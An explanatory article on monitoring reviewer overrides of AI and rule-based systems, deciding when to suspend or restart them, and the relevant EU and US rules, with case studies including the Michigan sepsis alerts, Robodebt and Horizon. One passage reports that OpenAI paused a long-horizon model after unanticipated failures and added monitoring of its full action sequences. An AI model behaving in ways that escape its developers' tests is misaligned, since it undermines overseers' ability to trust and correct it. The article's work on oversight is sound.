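The choice of chart matters more when data arrive slowly. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* reports simulations of charts that track unnecessary bone scans at a medical practice each quarter. An ordinary chart took an average of 23 quarters, or nearly six years, to detect a change. Two types of cumulative-sum chart took about seven quarters, and a chart that gives recent quarters more weight took 5.5.

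An office can also update the total after every claim, which lets it respond to a sudden fault before the weekly figures are ready. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives a formula for this. A chart designed to detect a rise in the override rate from 6.8% to 9.6% adds log(0.096 / 0.068), or 0.345, for each override and subtracts 0.031 for each approval, so about 11 approvals cancel out one override.

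### Errors that leave the override rate unchanged

All these charts depend on reviewers noticing errors. Suppose the system's errors double from 500 to 1,000 a month, but the reviewers have come to trust it and now correct only 30% of them instead of 60%. They correct 300 errors and mistakenly override 360 of the 9,000 correct recommendations. The override rate is 6.6%, slightly lower than before, while missed errors have risen from 200 to 700.

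The office should at least have a lower limit as well as an upper one. If the system stays the same but reviewers approve half the claims without reading them, the override rate will halve to 3.4%, well below the office's lower limit of 5.3%. Sibanda and Sibanda's chart was two-sided, with one part designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a poor outcome and another to detect a halving. But having both limits is little help when the override rate is 6.6%, because the two changes have almost cancelled each other out.

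A gradual rise in agreement is also hard to interpret. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform with past chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected an AI system's output on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement showed no trend at one trust, but at the other the fitted probability that a reader would accept the output rose from roughly 70% to 83%.

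The readers whose agreement rose were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, while those at the first trust were mostly experienced radiographers with sessions set aside for the work. Fatigue or inexperience might have made the trainees less critical, or the trainees might have learned when the software was reliable. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing the correct answers. No reader's results crossed the limits on the researchers' cumulative-sum charts. The study was small, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the platform.

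Seeded test cases provide some of the missing answers. An organisation mixes cases whose answers it already knows into the normal work without telling reviewers which they are. Airport security does this when software inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it.

The claims office could take old claims that a specialist has settled, change the names and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. If it used 30 of these a month, reviewers who correct 60% of errors would correct 18 on average, and reviewers who correct 30% would correct nine. If the office raised an alarm whenever reviewers corrected 13 or fewer, it would detect a drop from 60% to 30% in a given month about 96% of the time. While the rate stayed at 60%, there would be a false alarm about one month in 20. At nine minutes each, the test claims would take reviewers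 four and a half hours a month.

The software must prevent these claims from producing real letters or payments. The office should also vary the errors, because reviewers who learn to recognise a planted forgery may still miss a genuine misreading of the policy. Planted errors measure only how often reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

A random audit of approvals, using the blind second review described earlier, can uncover other kinds of error. Even a sample of 300 approvals can reveal a large change. If 700 of the 9,340 approved recommendations were wrong, the sample would contain about 22 errors on average, up from about six. The office would learn from the planted claims that its reviewers are missing more errors, and it could use the audit to estimate how many are getting through.

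### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a questionnaire. The profile determined what help they could receive. Job centre staff could change the profile if they thought the software was wrong.

Clerks at Polish job centres changed the profile that software had assigned to an unemployed person in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights organisation. Possible reasons for the low rate include lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective.

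The low rate limits how many wrong profiles staff could have corrected through overrides, though it does not show how accurate the profiles were. If the system gave one person in ten the wrong profile, staff corrected at most 6% of those profiles, even if every override was right. Staff could also have helped people choose answers that led to a different profile, and the record would have shown agreement.

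A rule requiring a review when overrides rose above a set limit would never have triggered one here. Requiring a review when overrides fell below a minimum could have prompted the ministry to give staff a sample of cases without the computer's profile and compare the answers. Instead, pressure came from outside the ministry in 2018, when Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had regulated the collection of data for profiling. The government abandoned the system the following year.

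### Published thresholds

Published thresholds are mostly rules of thumb. *Objective Prison Classification* (2004), a guide by James Austin and Patricia Hardyman for American prisons that use a points system to assign security levels, treats a discretionary override rate of 5% to 15% as reasonable. The Polish rate would have been far below that range. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, an American charity, has advised local authorities to keep overrides to roughly 15% to 20% for tools that help decide whether to lock up a young person before a court hearing.

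Before adopting another organisation's threshold for disagreement, an organisation needs to know whether it is a percentage of all recommendations or of only one type. Suppose a tool recommends release for 700 young people and detention for 300, and staff detain 105 of those recommended for release. That is 15% of the release recommendations but 10.5% of all recommendations.

An override rate within the range can also be misleading. Federal probation officers overrode 10.6% of risk levels, which is between 5% and 15%, yet their changes made the predictions worse. The ranges are useful for deciding when to ask questions, but not very useful for judging whether the overrides are accurate.

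In hospitals, a 15% limit would flag almost every drug alert. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A hospital therefore has to compare each alert's override rate with those of other alerts, or with its own past rate, to decide which alerts to examine first. Doctors' comments can also help. Partners HealthCare used angry comments to identify broken rules.

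Some hospitals have organised larger clean-ups. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts in use, which fired about 488,000 times a week. In its Clickbusters programme, which Allison McCoy and colleagues described in 2022, staff volunteered to review alerts and improve or remove them. In two three-month rounds, they reviewed 84 alerts and reduced the weekly total by more than 70,000, or 15%. This spared doctors many interruptions, but the number of alerts doesn't measure whether patients were safer.

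In 2024, the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how often AI results agree with radiologists' reports. Participating departments can compare their rates with national figures and with those of similar facilities, according to the ACR's support page. If one hospital's disagreement rate is 12% and similar hospitals using the same software have a rate of 5%, the difference probably comes from that hospital's scanners, patients or radiologists. If rates rise at all the hospitals after an update, the software is the first thing to check.

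The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a language model extracts the radiologist's findings from each report, according to the ICE Community's summary of a journal article on the registry. Extraction mistakes can therefore appear as disagreements between the radiologist and the AI system. Second, if radiologists see the AI result before they write their reports, automation bias could raise agreement at every hospital, and each hospital's raised rate would look normal beside the national figures.

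### Subgroups, reasons and severity

A serious fault that affects only a small group of claims can barely change the overall override rate. Suppose reviewers normally override ten of the 150 recommendations made each month on claims with photographed documents, but override 45 after an update. The overall rate rises only from 6.8% to 7.15%, which is within its normal weekly variation. Within the group, however, 45 overrides is 11 standard deviations above the expected number.

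The office could monitor many groups separately, such as claims from each region, in each language and with each type of document, but every chart can produce false alarms. With 40 groups and limits at three standard deviations, the office would get a false alarm about every nine weeks. Luis and colleagues, who ran separate charts for each type of X-ray finding and each direction of change, warn that some of their signals may have been due to chance. The office could choose in advance a few groups where an error is likely or especially harmful, and use wider limits for the rest.

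Reason codes can reveal a change even when the total number of overrides stays the same. If overrides for missed evidence rise from 160 to 240 a month and those based on a feeling about a stain fall from 520 to 440, the total is still 680. The office should investigate the rise, because overrides for missed evidence are usually right.

The office should investigate the most serious errors after a single confirmed case, even if the reviewer caught the error and nobody was harmed. For example, the system might recommend refusing emergency accommodation to a family with a newborn baby because it has confused two addresses. The office should define severity by what would have happened if the reviewer had approved the output, because otherwise it could overlook dangerous errors that reviewers catch in time.

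Some reviews should start before anyone disagrees. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for people who perform ultrasound scans, proposes six events that should lead to a formal reassessment:

- a major software update
- a change of equipment or settings
- a substantial change in the patients
- an unexpected cluster of errors
- a deterioration in figures such as the override rate
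- a safety notice, regulatory action or new evidence of harm

The list is the author's proposal, and nobody has tested whether departments that use it find faults sooner. But it makes sense to check a system when the conditions under which the organisation approved it have changed. For example, the claims office could run its saved test cases when version 4.3 arrives, without waiting for reviewers to complain.

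### What a review involves

The person who leads the review should not have built the model or have a financial interest in its approval. In their 2011 guidance, banking regulators wanted people with the incentive and technical knowledge to challenge a model, and enough influence to get it changed. The Basel standards require a bank's credit risk control unit to be independent of the staff who make loans. In the claims office, the leader might come from internal audit and would need help from a senior assessor, a data analyst and an engineer from the provider. The manager who sets the reviewers' productivity targets should give evidence but not lead the review, because the targets may be part of the problem.

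The team should first check whether the disagreements reflect a problem with the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology AI tools that it developed. For four of them, radiologists can accept an output, reject it or send it for correction. One week, a tool that measures body composition received many more of these responses than usual, because a new user who wanted another tool's results had been responding to the wrong ones. The team explained the mistake and improved its training material.

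Next, the team should find out what changed. At the Mayo Clinic, use of another tool fell to zero because staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the scans no longer reached the software. A claims office might discover that a new web form compresses photographs until the text in them is unreadable. Running the saved test cases on the old and new versions of the model would show whether it has changed, but the team would need the original files from recent claims to find a fault in the form.

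These checks require old records. In the British X-ray study, the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, so Luis and colleagues could not complete two of their three analyses at one trust. If the claims office uses a chart that takes ten weeks to detect a small change, it needs to keep its records for much longer than ten weeks.

The team can then have a specialist decide who was right in a random sample of overrides, which helps to distinguish a worse model from worse reviewing. Suppose the override rate has risen to 9.6%. If the model is making twice as many errors, about 63% of the overrides are right. If the model is unchanged and reviewers have started overriding 7% of its correct recommendations, only about 31% are right. A sample of 100 overrides would easily distinguish these cases, and would take the specialist 50 hours at half an hour each. The team also needs a sample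 of approvals, because overrides don't include the errors that reviewers missed.

| Finding | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model got worse | The new version fails test cases that the old one passed, and more overrides are right | The provider corrects the model |
| The inputs changed | The model passes its old test cases but fails on files from the new web form | The office repairs the form and checks recent claims |
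| The claims changed | Overrides have risen only because difficult claims are more common | The office adjusts the expected rate and checks that the system suits the new mix |
| Reviewers override too much | The model is no worse, and fewer overrides are right | Managers clarify the criteria and discuss examples with reviewers |
| Reviewers miss errors | They catch fewer planted errors, and the audit finds more wrong approvals | Managers reduce time pressure and retrain reviewers |
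| The policy is unclear | Specialists agree on the facts but reach different decisions | Whoever is responsible for the policy makes a ruling |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An update might introduce errors that make reviewers suspicious, so they start overriding correct recommendations too. Correcting the model would then reverse only part of the rise in overrides, and reviewers would need evidence that the new version was better before they trusted it again.

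European banking guidelines allow for the possibility that the overrides are at fault. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) lists overrides of a model's inputs separately from overrides of its outputs. The rule in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* is that banks should regularly compare a model's performance before and after staff override its outputs. If the overrides have significantly reduced its predictive power, the bank should take measures to ensure that staff apply them correctly.

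If the reviewers turn out to be wrong, managers should handle the finding carefully, because reviewers may stop overriding altogether if they think managers are looking for someone to blame. The office should show them the cases they got wrong and ask why they disagreed. One reviewer may have misunderstood the policy, while another may know something about local builders that neither the system nor the specialist took into account. If one person made most of the mistaken overrides, the rest of the team doesn't need retraining.

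The office should set a deadline for the review and name the person who must act on its findings. It should also tell reviewers what happened to their reports. The Mayo Clinic notifies the person who reported an error once the team has resolved it, which gives staff a reason to report the next one.

Sometimes the team will find no cause. A single alarm could be due to chance, but if the override rate stays high, there may be a fault that the tests do not cover. The team should then collect more cases and examine them by hand. Raising the limit would stop the alarms without explaining why reviewers disagree with the system.

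## Suspending a use of the system and bringing it back

During the review, the claims office has to decide whether to keep using the AI system. About 500 claims go through it every working day. If the latest version is faulty and stays in use, the office will decide another 2,500 claims with its help during a week of investigation. If the version is sound, stopping it will only make homeowners wait.

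### What to stop

| What stops | Example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | The system still estimates repair costs but no longer recommends refusals | Only one kind of output is going wrong |
| One group of users | New reviewers work without recommendations until they finish their training | The outputs are fine, but some people accept them too readily |
| One site | A branch with a new scanner decides its claims by hand | The fault depends on local equipment or local cases |
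| The whole system | Reviewers decide every claim from the file alone | Nobody can tell yet which outputs the fault affects |

The office can suspend part of the system only if the software allows that part to be turned off separately. Apple was able to turn off summaries of news notifications and leave other summaries on. An office that doesn't ask its provider about this before buying may have to choose between stopping everything and stopping nothing when the first serious fault appears.

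The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This provision, Manage 2.4, appears in *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST is now revising. Presumably, superseding a system means replacing it, disengaging it means taking it out of the decision while it keeps running, and deactivating it means switching it off. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the American privacy organisation EPIC, lists a related action, deciding whether to bypass or deactivate components as well as whole systems.

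Some faults call for a suspension only at certain sites. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of clinical AI across several hospitals, found that models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way round. A hospital group might therefore have to suspend a model at its teaching hospital while a smaller hospital safely keeps using it.

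An organisation can also define a suspension by the kind of document the system helps to write. In 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause the use of AI in court statements. A pause like this is harder to apply than to announce. If an officer has software summarise an interview, then copies parts of the summary into a statement by hand, her force would have to decide whether the pause covers the summary too. The officer would need to know the answer before she started writing.

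### The cost of stopping and the cost of carrying on

Suppose the override rate has jumped to 9.6%, and the office thinks there is a 30% chance that the new version makes twice as many errors as the old one. If it does, 760 decisions a month will be wrong after review instead of 580, or 45 more a week. If each wrong decision costs €2,000, including the homeowner's loss and the work of undoing it, each week of using the faulty version would cost an extra €90,000.

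Without the system, a reviewer might need 18 minutes per claim instead of nine, so half of the week's 2,500 claims would have to wait. If each waiting claim costs €20 in overtime, temporary accommodation and complaints, a week's suspension costs €25,000. The office pays this whether or not the version is faulty. The example assumes that reviewers working alone are as accurate as the office normally is.

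Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *F* the weekly harm it would do and *S* the weekly cost of a suspension. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pF*, so the office should suspend the system when:

*p* > *S* / *F*

Here that means a probability above 28%, so 30% is just high enough that the office should stop. A small risk of a very serious error lowers the threshold considerably. If one of the 45 extra errors would leave a family homeless and do €100,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 13%.

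A suspension costs much less once the office knows where the fault lies. Suppose the review finds that the new version fails only on photographed documents, which appear in about 38 claims a week, and that this leads to five extra errors, or €10,000 of harm. Suspending the whole system would prevent that harm but cost €25,000 a week. Deciding only those 38 claims by hand would delay about 38 others and cost roughly €750. A sensible office might therefore suspend the whole system on the first day, when it knows little about the fault, and restore most of it as soon as it has narrowed down the cause.

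A long suspension would also build up a backlog. After four weeks, 5,000 claims would be waiting, and reviewers working without the system would need another four weeks to clear them even if no new claims arrived. The office would have to hire temporary assessors or find a better fallback well before then.

### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

In this example a day's suspension costs €5,000, so the office can afford to let the senior assessor on duty order one without asking anybody. The manager responsible for the system could then have two working days to confirm or lift the suspension. Under Manage 2.4, such responsibilities should be "assigned and understood". The assessor needs to know that she has the authority, where the switch is, and that nobody will punish her for a false alarm.

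Restarting a suspended use of the system should require more authority than suspending it, because a mistaken restart exposes homeowners to the fault again after the office has said it is fixed. The manager who has to meet the monthly target for decided claims shouldn't approve a restart alone.

A suspension doesn't need proof of a fault, only enough evidence to push the probability over the threshold, and the office can collect more once the system has stopped. For example, a specialist could check 20 recent overrides in ten hours. As before, about 63% of them should be right if the system's errors have doubled, and about 31% if reviewers have merely become stricter. Starting from a 30% chance of a fault, and assuming that these are the only two explanations:

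| Overrides that were right, out of 20 | Chance that the version is faulty |
|---|---|
| 6 | Below 1% |
| 10 | About 50% |
| 13 | 98% |

If the reviewers were right six times, the office could lift the suspension on Wednesday and talk to them instead. If they were right ten times, it should keep the system off and check another 20.

### Fallbacks, and who needs to know

Going back to the previous version is often the quickest fallback, and OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025. It works only if the provider has kept the old version and the fault is in the new one. If the fault is in the web form, for example, going back from version 4.2 to version 4.1 won't fix it.

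The alternative is for people to do the work. Under Manage 2.1, another provision of the NIST framework, organisations should consider workable non-AI alternatives, and it makes sense to do this before the system goes live. The office should know how many claims its reviewers can decide unaided, which claims they would take first, and who could help. If they can manage only half, they should start with homeowners who have nowhere to live and leave claims for damaged garden sheds until later.

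The office also has to deal with outputs that the system produced before it stopped. Some recommendations will still be in reviewers' queues, and refusal letters that reviewers approved that morning may go out at five o'clock. Stopping new recommendations affects neither, so someone has to hold the letters and clear the queues to keep reviewers from working from the old recommendations.

The office should tell reviewers about the suspension first and briefly explain what to do instead. It should tell the provider the same day, because the provider's other customers may have the same fault. Anyone else who receives the system's outputs should be told which dates and claims are in doubt. Homeowners whose claims are late should get an honest reason and a new date. If the office may have wrongly refused a claim, it should contact the homeowner without waiting for an appeal.

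Starbucks had an easy fallback when it dropped an AI tool for counting stock in 2026. It had introduced the tool in its North American stores in September 2025. Staff scanned the shelves with a tablet, and software developed with the company NomadGo counted items such as milk and syrup. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months*, citing Reuters, reports that the tool frequently miscounted and mislabelled items and confused similar kinds of milk. The tool also missed a bottle of peppermint syrup in a promotional video that Starbucks published.

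Workers complained about the tool's errors, according to *Starbucks abandons AI inventory tool after only nine months following multiple errors* (Hale, 2026). An internal newsletter then told them to count milk and drink ingredients the same way they counted everything else in the store. They had evidently been counting the other stock without the tool, so they still knew how to do it.

Starbucks removed the tool permanently, so it needed no conditions for a restart, but the decision came late. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that the company had already extended the tool to stores across the country when it told NomadGo of the decision on 3 April. If the tool lasted nine months, some stores must have kept using it for several weeks after that date. A few weeks of wrong syrup counts do little harm, but a hospital or a benefits office could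 not leave a faulty system in use for that long after deciding to remove it.

### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model made by Epic Systems, a medical software company, to estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The model gave a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 6 or higher triggered an alert.

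In the spring of 2020, nurses reported a large rise in alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalled that it "felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The committee decided to stop using the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient.

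*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the trouble to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh co-wrote the letter, so this is close to an official explanation.

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and compared a week before the first Covid-19 case with a week after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

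It is less clear that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate only from 9% to 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). The actual rate was 21%, so either the patients were sicker than before or the model had become worse at judging them. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious", which may be true but cannot be concluded from the count.

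Pausing the alerts was probably still right, since even accurate alerts are useless if nurses have no time to respond. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis, which might not suit patients with Covid-19. The hospital also lost less by pausing the alerts than it might have thought. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a separate evaluation in which only 12% of patients who triggered an alert went on to have sepsis, so staff had to examine eight patients to find one case.

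University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a deeper problem. Researchers examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included, but it did no better than chance on data from before treatment. It may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would make its warnings accurate but too late to be of much use.

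Wong and colleagues call the decision a pause, while Finlayson and colleagues also describe it as decommissioning the model. Neither account specifies what evidence the hospital would have needed before turning the alerts back on. If it had waited only for the number of alerts to return to normal, it could have restarted a model that gave little useful warning even in ordinary times.

### Conditions for a restart

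When the office stops the system, it should write down its conditions for a restart, before the backlog gives everyone a reason to lower them. The first condition is an explanation of the fault and evidence that the correction addresses it. A provider that only reports an improved version 4.3 hasn't met it.

The new version should then pass the saved test cases, including the claims that exposed the fault. It could pass those and still mishandle this month's claims, so the office should also run it silently, recording its recommendations without showing them to reviewers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and a restart is much the same. Silent running also avoids automation bias, because reviewers can't defer to recommendations they don't see.

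The silent test can be small if the fault was obvious. Suppose the old version was wrong on 40% of claims with photographed documents and the office wants to get back to the usual 5%. A specialist could check 30 of these claims in 15 hours, and the new version would pass with four errors or fewer. A fully repaired version would pass 98% of the time, and an unrepaired one about once in 660 attempts. But a version that was still wrong on 20% of these claims would pass about one time in four. The office would need to check more claims to rule that out, and should keep sampling after the restart.

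The Michigan study from 2024 suggests a further precaution, counting only outputs that come early enough to be useful. In the claims office, a correct recommendation should not count if the system produced it after a reviewer had typed in the plumber's invoice.

The system can return in stages. Two experienced reviewers might use it for small claims for a week, followed by all ten reviewers. Refusals could come last because wrong refusals do the most harm. Each stage needs its own limit for suspending the system again. Reviewers should see the test results so they know how far to trust the new version.

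OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case involving a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its tests before deployment had not covered, and it paused access. It built new tests from those failures and worked on the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows its developers' and users' intentions. It also added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more visibility and control. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

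Turning the failures into new tests was sensible, because otherwise the model could have passed the same incomplete tests again. Monitoring the whole sequence of steps also suits a system that works for a long time, since each step may look harmless on its own. OpenAI was both the provider and the user, so it could change the model and decide for itself when the model was ready. A claims office depends on its provider to fix the system, so it has good reason to run the final test itself.

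### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act start to apply, deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system if they have "reason to consider" that using it according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights within the meaning of Article 79(1). Paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out this duty. Deployers must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible, without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

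The words "reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold. A deployer that waits for its review to prove the fault has probably waited too long. The article doesn't specify how much evidence counts as a reason, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

The paragraph refers to suspending "that system" and doesn't mention single features or sites. An office that stopped only the refusals could argue that it had removed the risk, but it would be wise to get the regulator's view. The paragraph also doesn't require a fallback, specify who in the organisation decides, or set conditions for a restart. Another paragraph requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which would help a later investigation.

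According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk as defined in Article 79(1), the provider must also immediately investigate the causes, with any deployer who reported it, and inform the authorities.

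This gives the claims office a way to raise its complaint about photographed documents, if its system counts as high-risk. However, the provider has a duty to correct the system only if it breaks the Act, however often reviewers override it. A provider could accept that the system often misreads phone photographs and still argue that it complies, for instance because the instructions warn against using such photographs.

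*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, sets rules for American federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Because this requirement covers only the AI functionality, the agency can keep using the rest of the software.

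An agency could follow all of these practices and still have a tool that performs badly. The memorandum's opening pages require the agency to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level until the agency has fixed the problem. If the agency can't properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI altogether. Vought doesn't define an appropriate level, so each agency has to choose one. Where practicable, agencies must also make sure the AI has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

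An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. These are safeguards, but an agency that has not maintained its fallback can more easily claim an unacceptable impediment, because it can no longer manage without the tool.

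The other way is a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. A pilot could be a good way to bring back a repaired system in stages. An agency could also use one to keep a non-compliant system running under a new name, although it has to track the certification centrally. The minimum practices also don't apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI used as a component of national security systems.

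### Why suspensions come late

There is little direct research on how long organisations take to suspend a faulty AI system, but several pressures to delay are easy to identify.

One obstacle to suspending a system is sunk cost, the money and effort that an organisation has already spent and cannot recover. Suppose the claims office paid €600,000 for a three-year licence and has used it for a year. The money is gone whether or not the office suspends the system, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but the manager who argued for the purchase may find that hard to accept. National rollouts make this worse because more people have publicly supported the tool. Starbucks, for example, might have found it easier to stop after a trial in 50 stores.

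Contracts can add costs that are not sunk. The provider might charge a fee for going back to an older version, or own the format used to store the office's corrected claims, so that the office would have to start again if it left. Vought advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent this kind of dependence on one vendor, and to keep rights to their data. A deployer could also negotiate terms that let it suspend the system without penalty and require the provider to keep the previous version available for, say, six months.

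Reviewers get worse at deciding claims without the system if they never do it. A reviewer who joined the claims office last year may never have decided a claim unaided. Each claim could then take her 30 minutes instead of the 18 in the earlier example, which would reduce the number she can decide each day from 25 to 15. The office could maintain the skill by having every reviewer work without the system for half a day each month. At the slower pace, this would delay about 125 of the month's 10,000 claims, and the office would also learn how long unaided decisions take.

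Suspensions also stall when several people could order one and each expects another to do it. In the United States, the individual who accepts the risk of a high-impact use must sign its impact assessment, which puts at least one person on record. But having signed, that person has a reason to overlook problems with the system. The office would do better to also give someone else, such as the head of internal audit, the power to stop it.

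The Michigan hospital acted fairly quickly, probably in part because the nurses who noticed the problem were also suffering from it. If the model had started producing too few alerts, their shifts would have become quieter and they might not have complained. In the claims office, the reviewers and their manager see the override rate and bear the burden of a suspension, while a wrongful refusal harms a homeowner who never sees that rate.

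## What happens when these mechanisms are missing

Public inquiries and lawsuits have examined several organisations that let people contest a computer's output but did little in response. Three of the best-documented systems were ordinary software that did not learn from data, so they were not AI in the sense that the claims system is. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes, the British Post Office's Horizon system kept branch accounts, and Michigan's MiDAS system applied fixed rules to unemployment claims.

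These three systems are still relevant here because a correction requires the same steps whatever produced the error. Someone has to record it, work out which other cases it affects, and get the system changed. Judges and inquiries with the power to demand documents have traced those steps in detail for these systems, which hardly anyone has done for an AI system.

A fixed rule makes the same mistake in every case it fits, so a single well-reasoned reversal can cast doubt on thousands of decisions. A model that is wrong 5% of the time makes more scattered mistakes, so reviewers learn less about its other decisions from one reversal. These organisations therefore had clearer warnings than most users of AI will get.

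### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often covered a whole year. If someone did not explain a difference, the department spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits above what a person with that average income would have received.

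Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if she hid A$500 every fortnight. She then has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The most important disagreement came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt. Other members also set debts aside. The department applied these decisions only to the people who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income.

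The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the tribunal as one of the checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the cases public. By not appealing, it shielded the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, from bad publicity.

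Some of the rulings did not reach the people who should have studied them. Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews of contested decisions. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she admitted to the commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

In the claims office's terms, the tribunal had settled a question of policy, but nobody was responsible for checking which other debts its answer covered. The department could have suspended one use case, issuing debts based on averages, while it appealed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or, if it disagreed, by letting a court decide.

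The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling. According to the Federal Court, the government had by then unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million under a settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations address the lack of a link between tribunal rulings and the scheme. They include a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy questions and bring them to the department's attention, and another to publish such decisions. With both systems in place, an official could still ignore a ruling, but other people could see that she had.

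### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system made by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and if a branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

Many subpostmasters insisted that the shortfalls were false. They could complain to a helpline, but for much of the time Horizon was in use, the screen for closing their accounts had no option to dispute a figure. Before the branch could begin its next accounting period, a subpostmaster had to either pay at once or accept the sum as a debt to settle later. As a result, a disputed shortfall looked like an accepted one in the records.

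Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors, some of which could produce false shortfalls. They corrected faults and sometimes individual branches' accounts. But the Post Office could prosecute a subpostmaster over a shortfall, and she could not search the log to find out whether a known error explained it.

The Post Office kept using Horizon's figures in court. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew.

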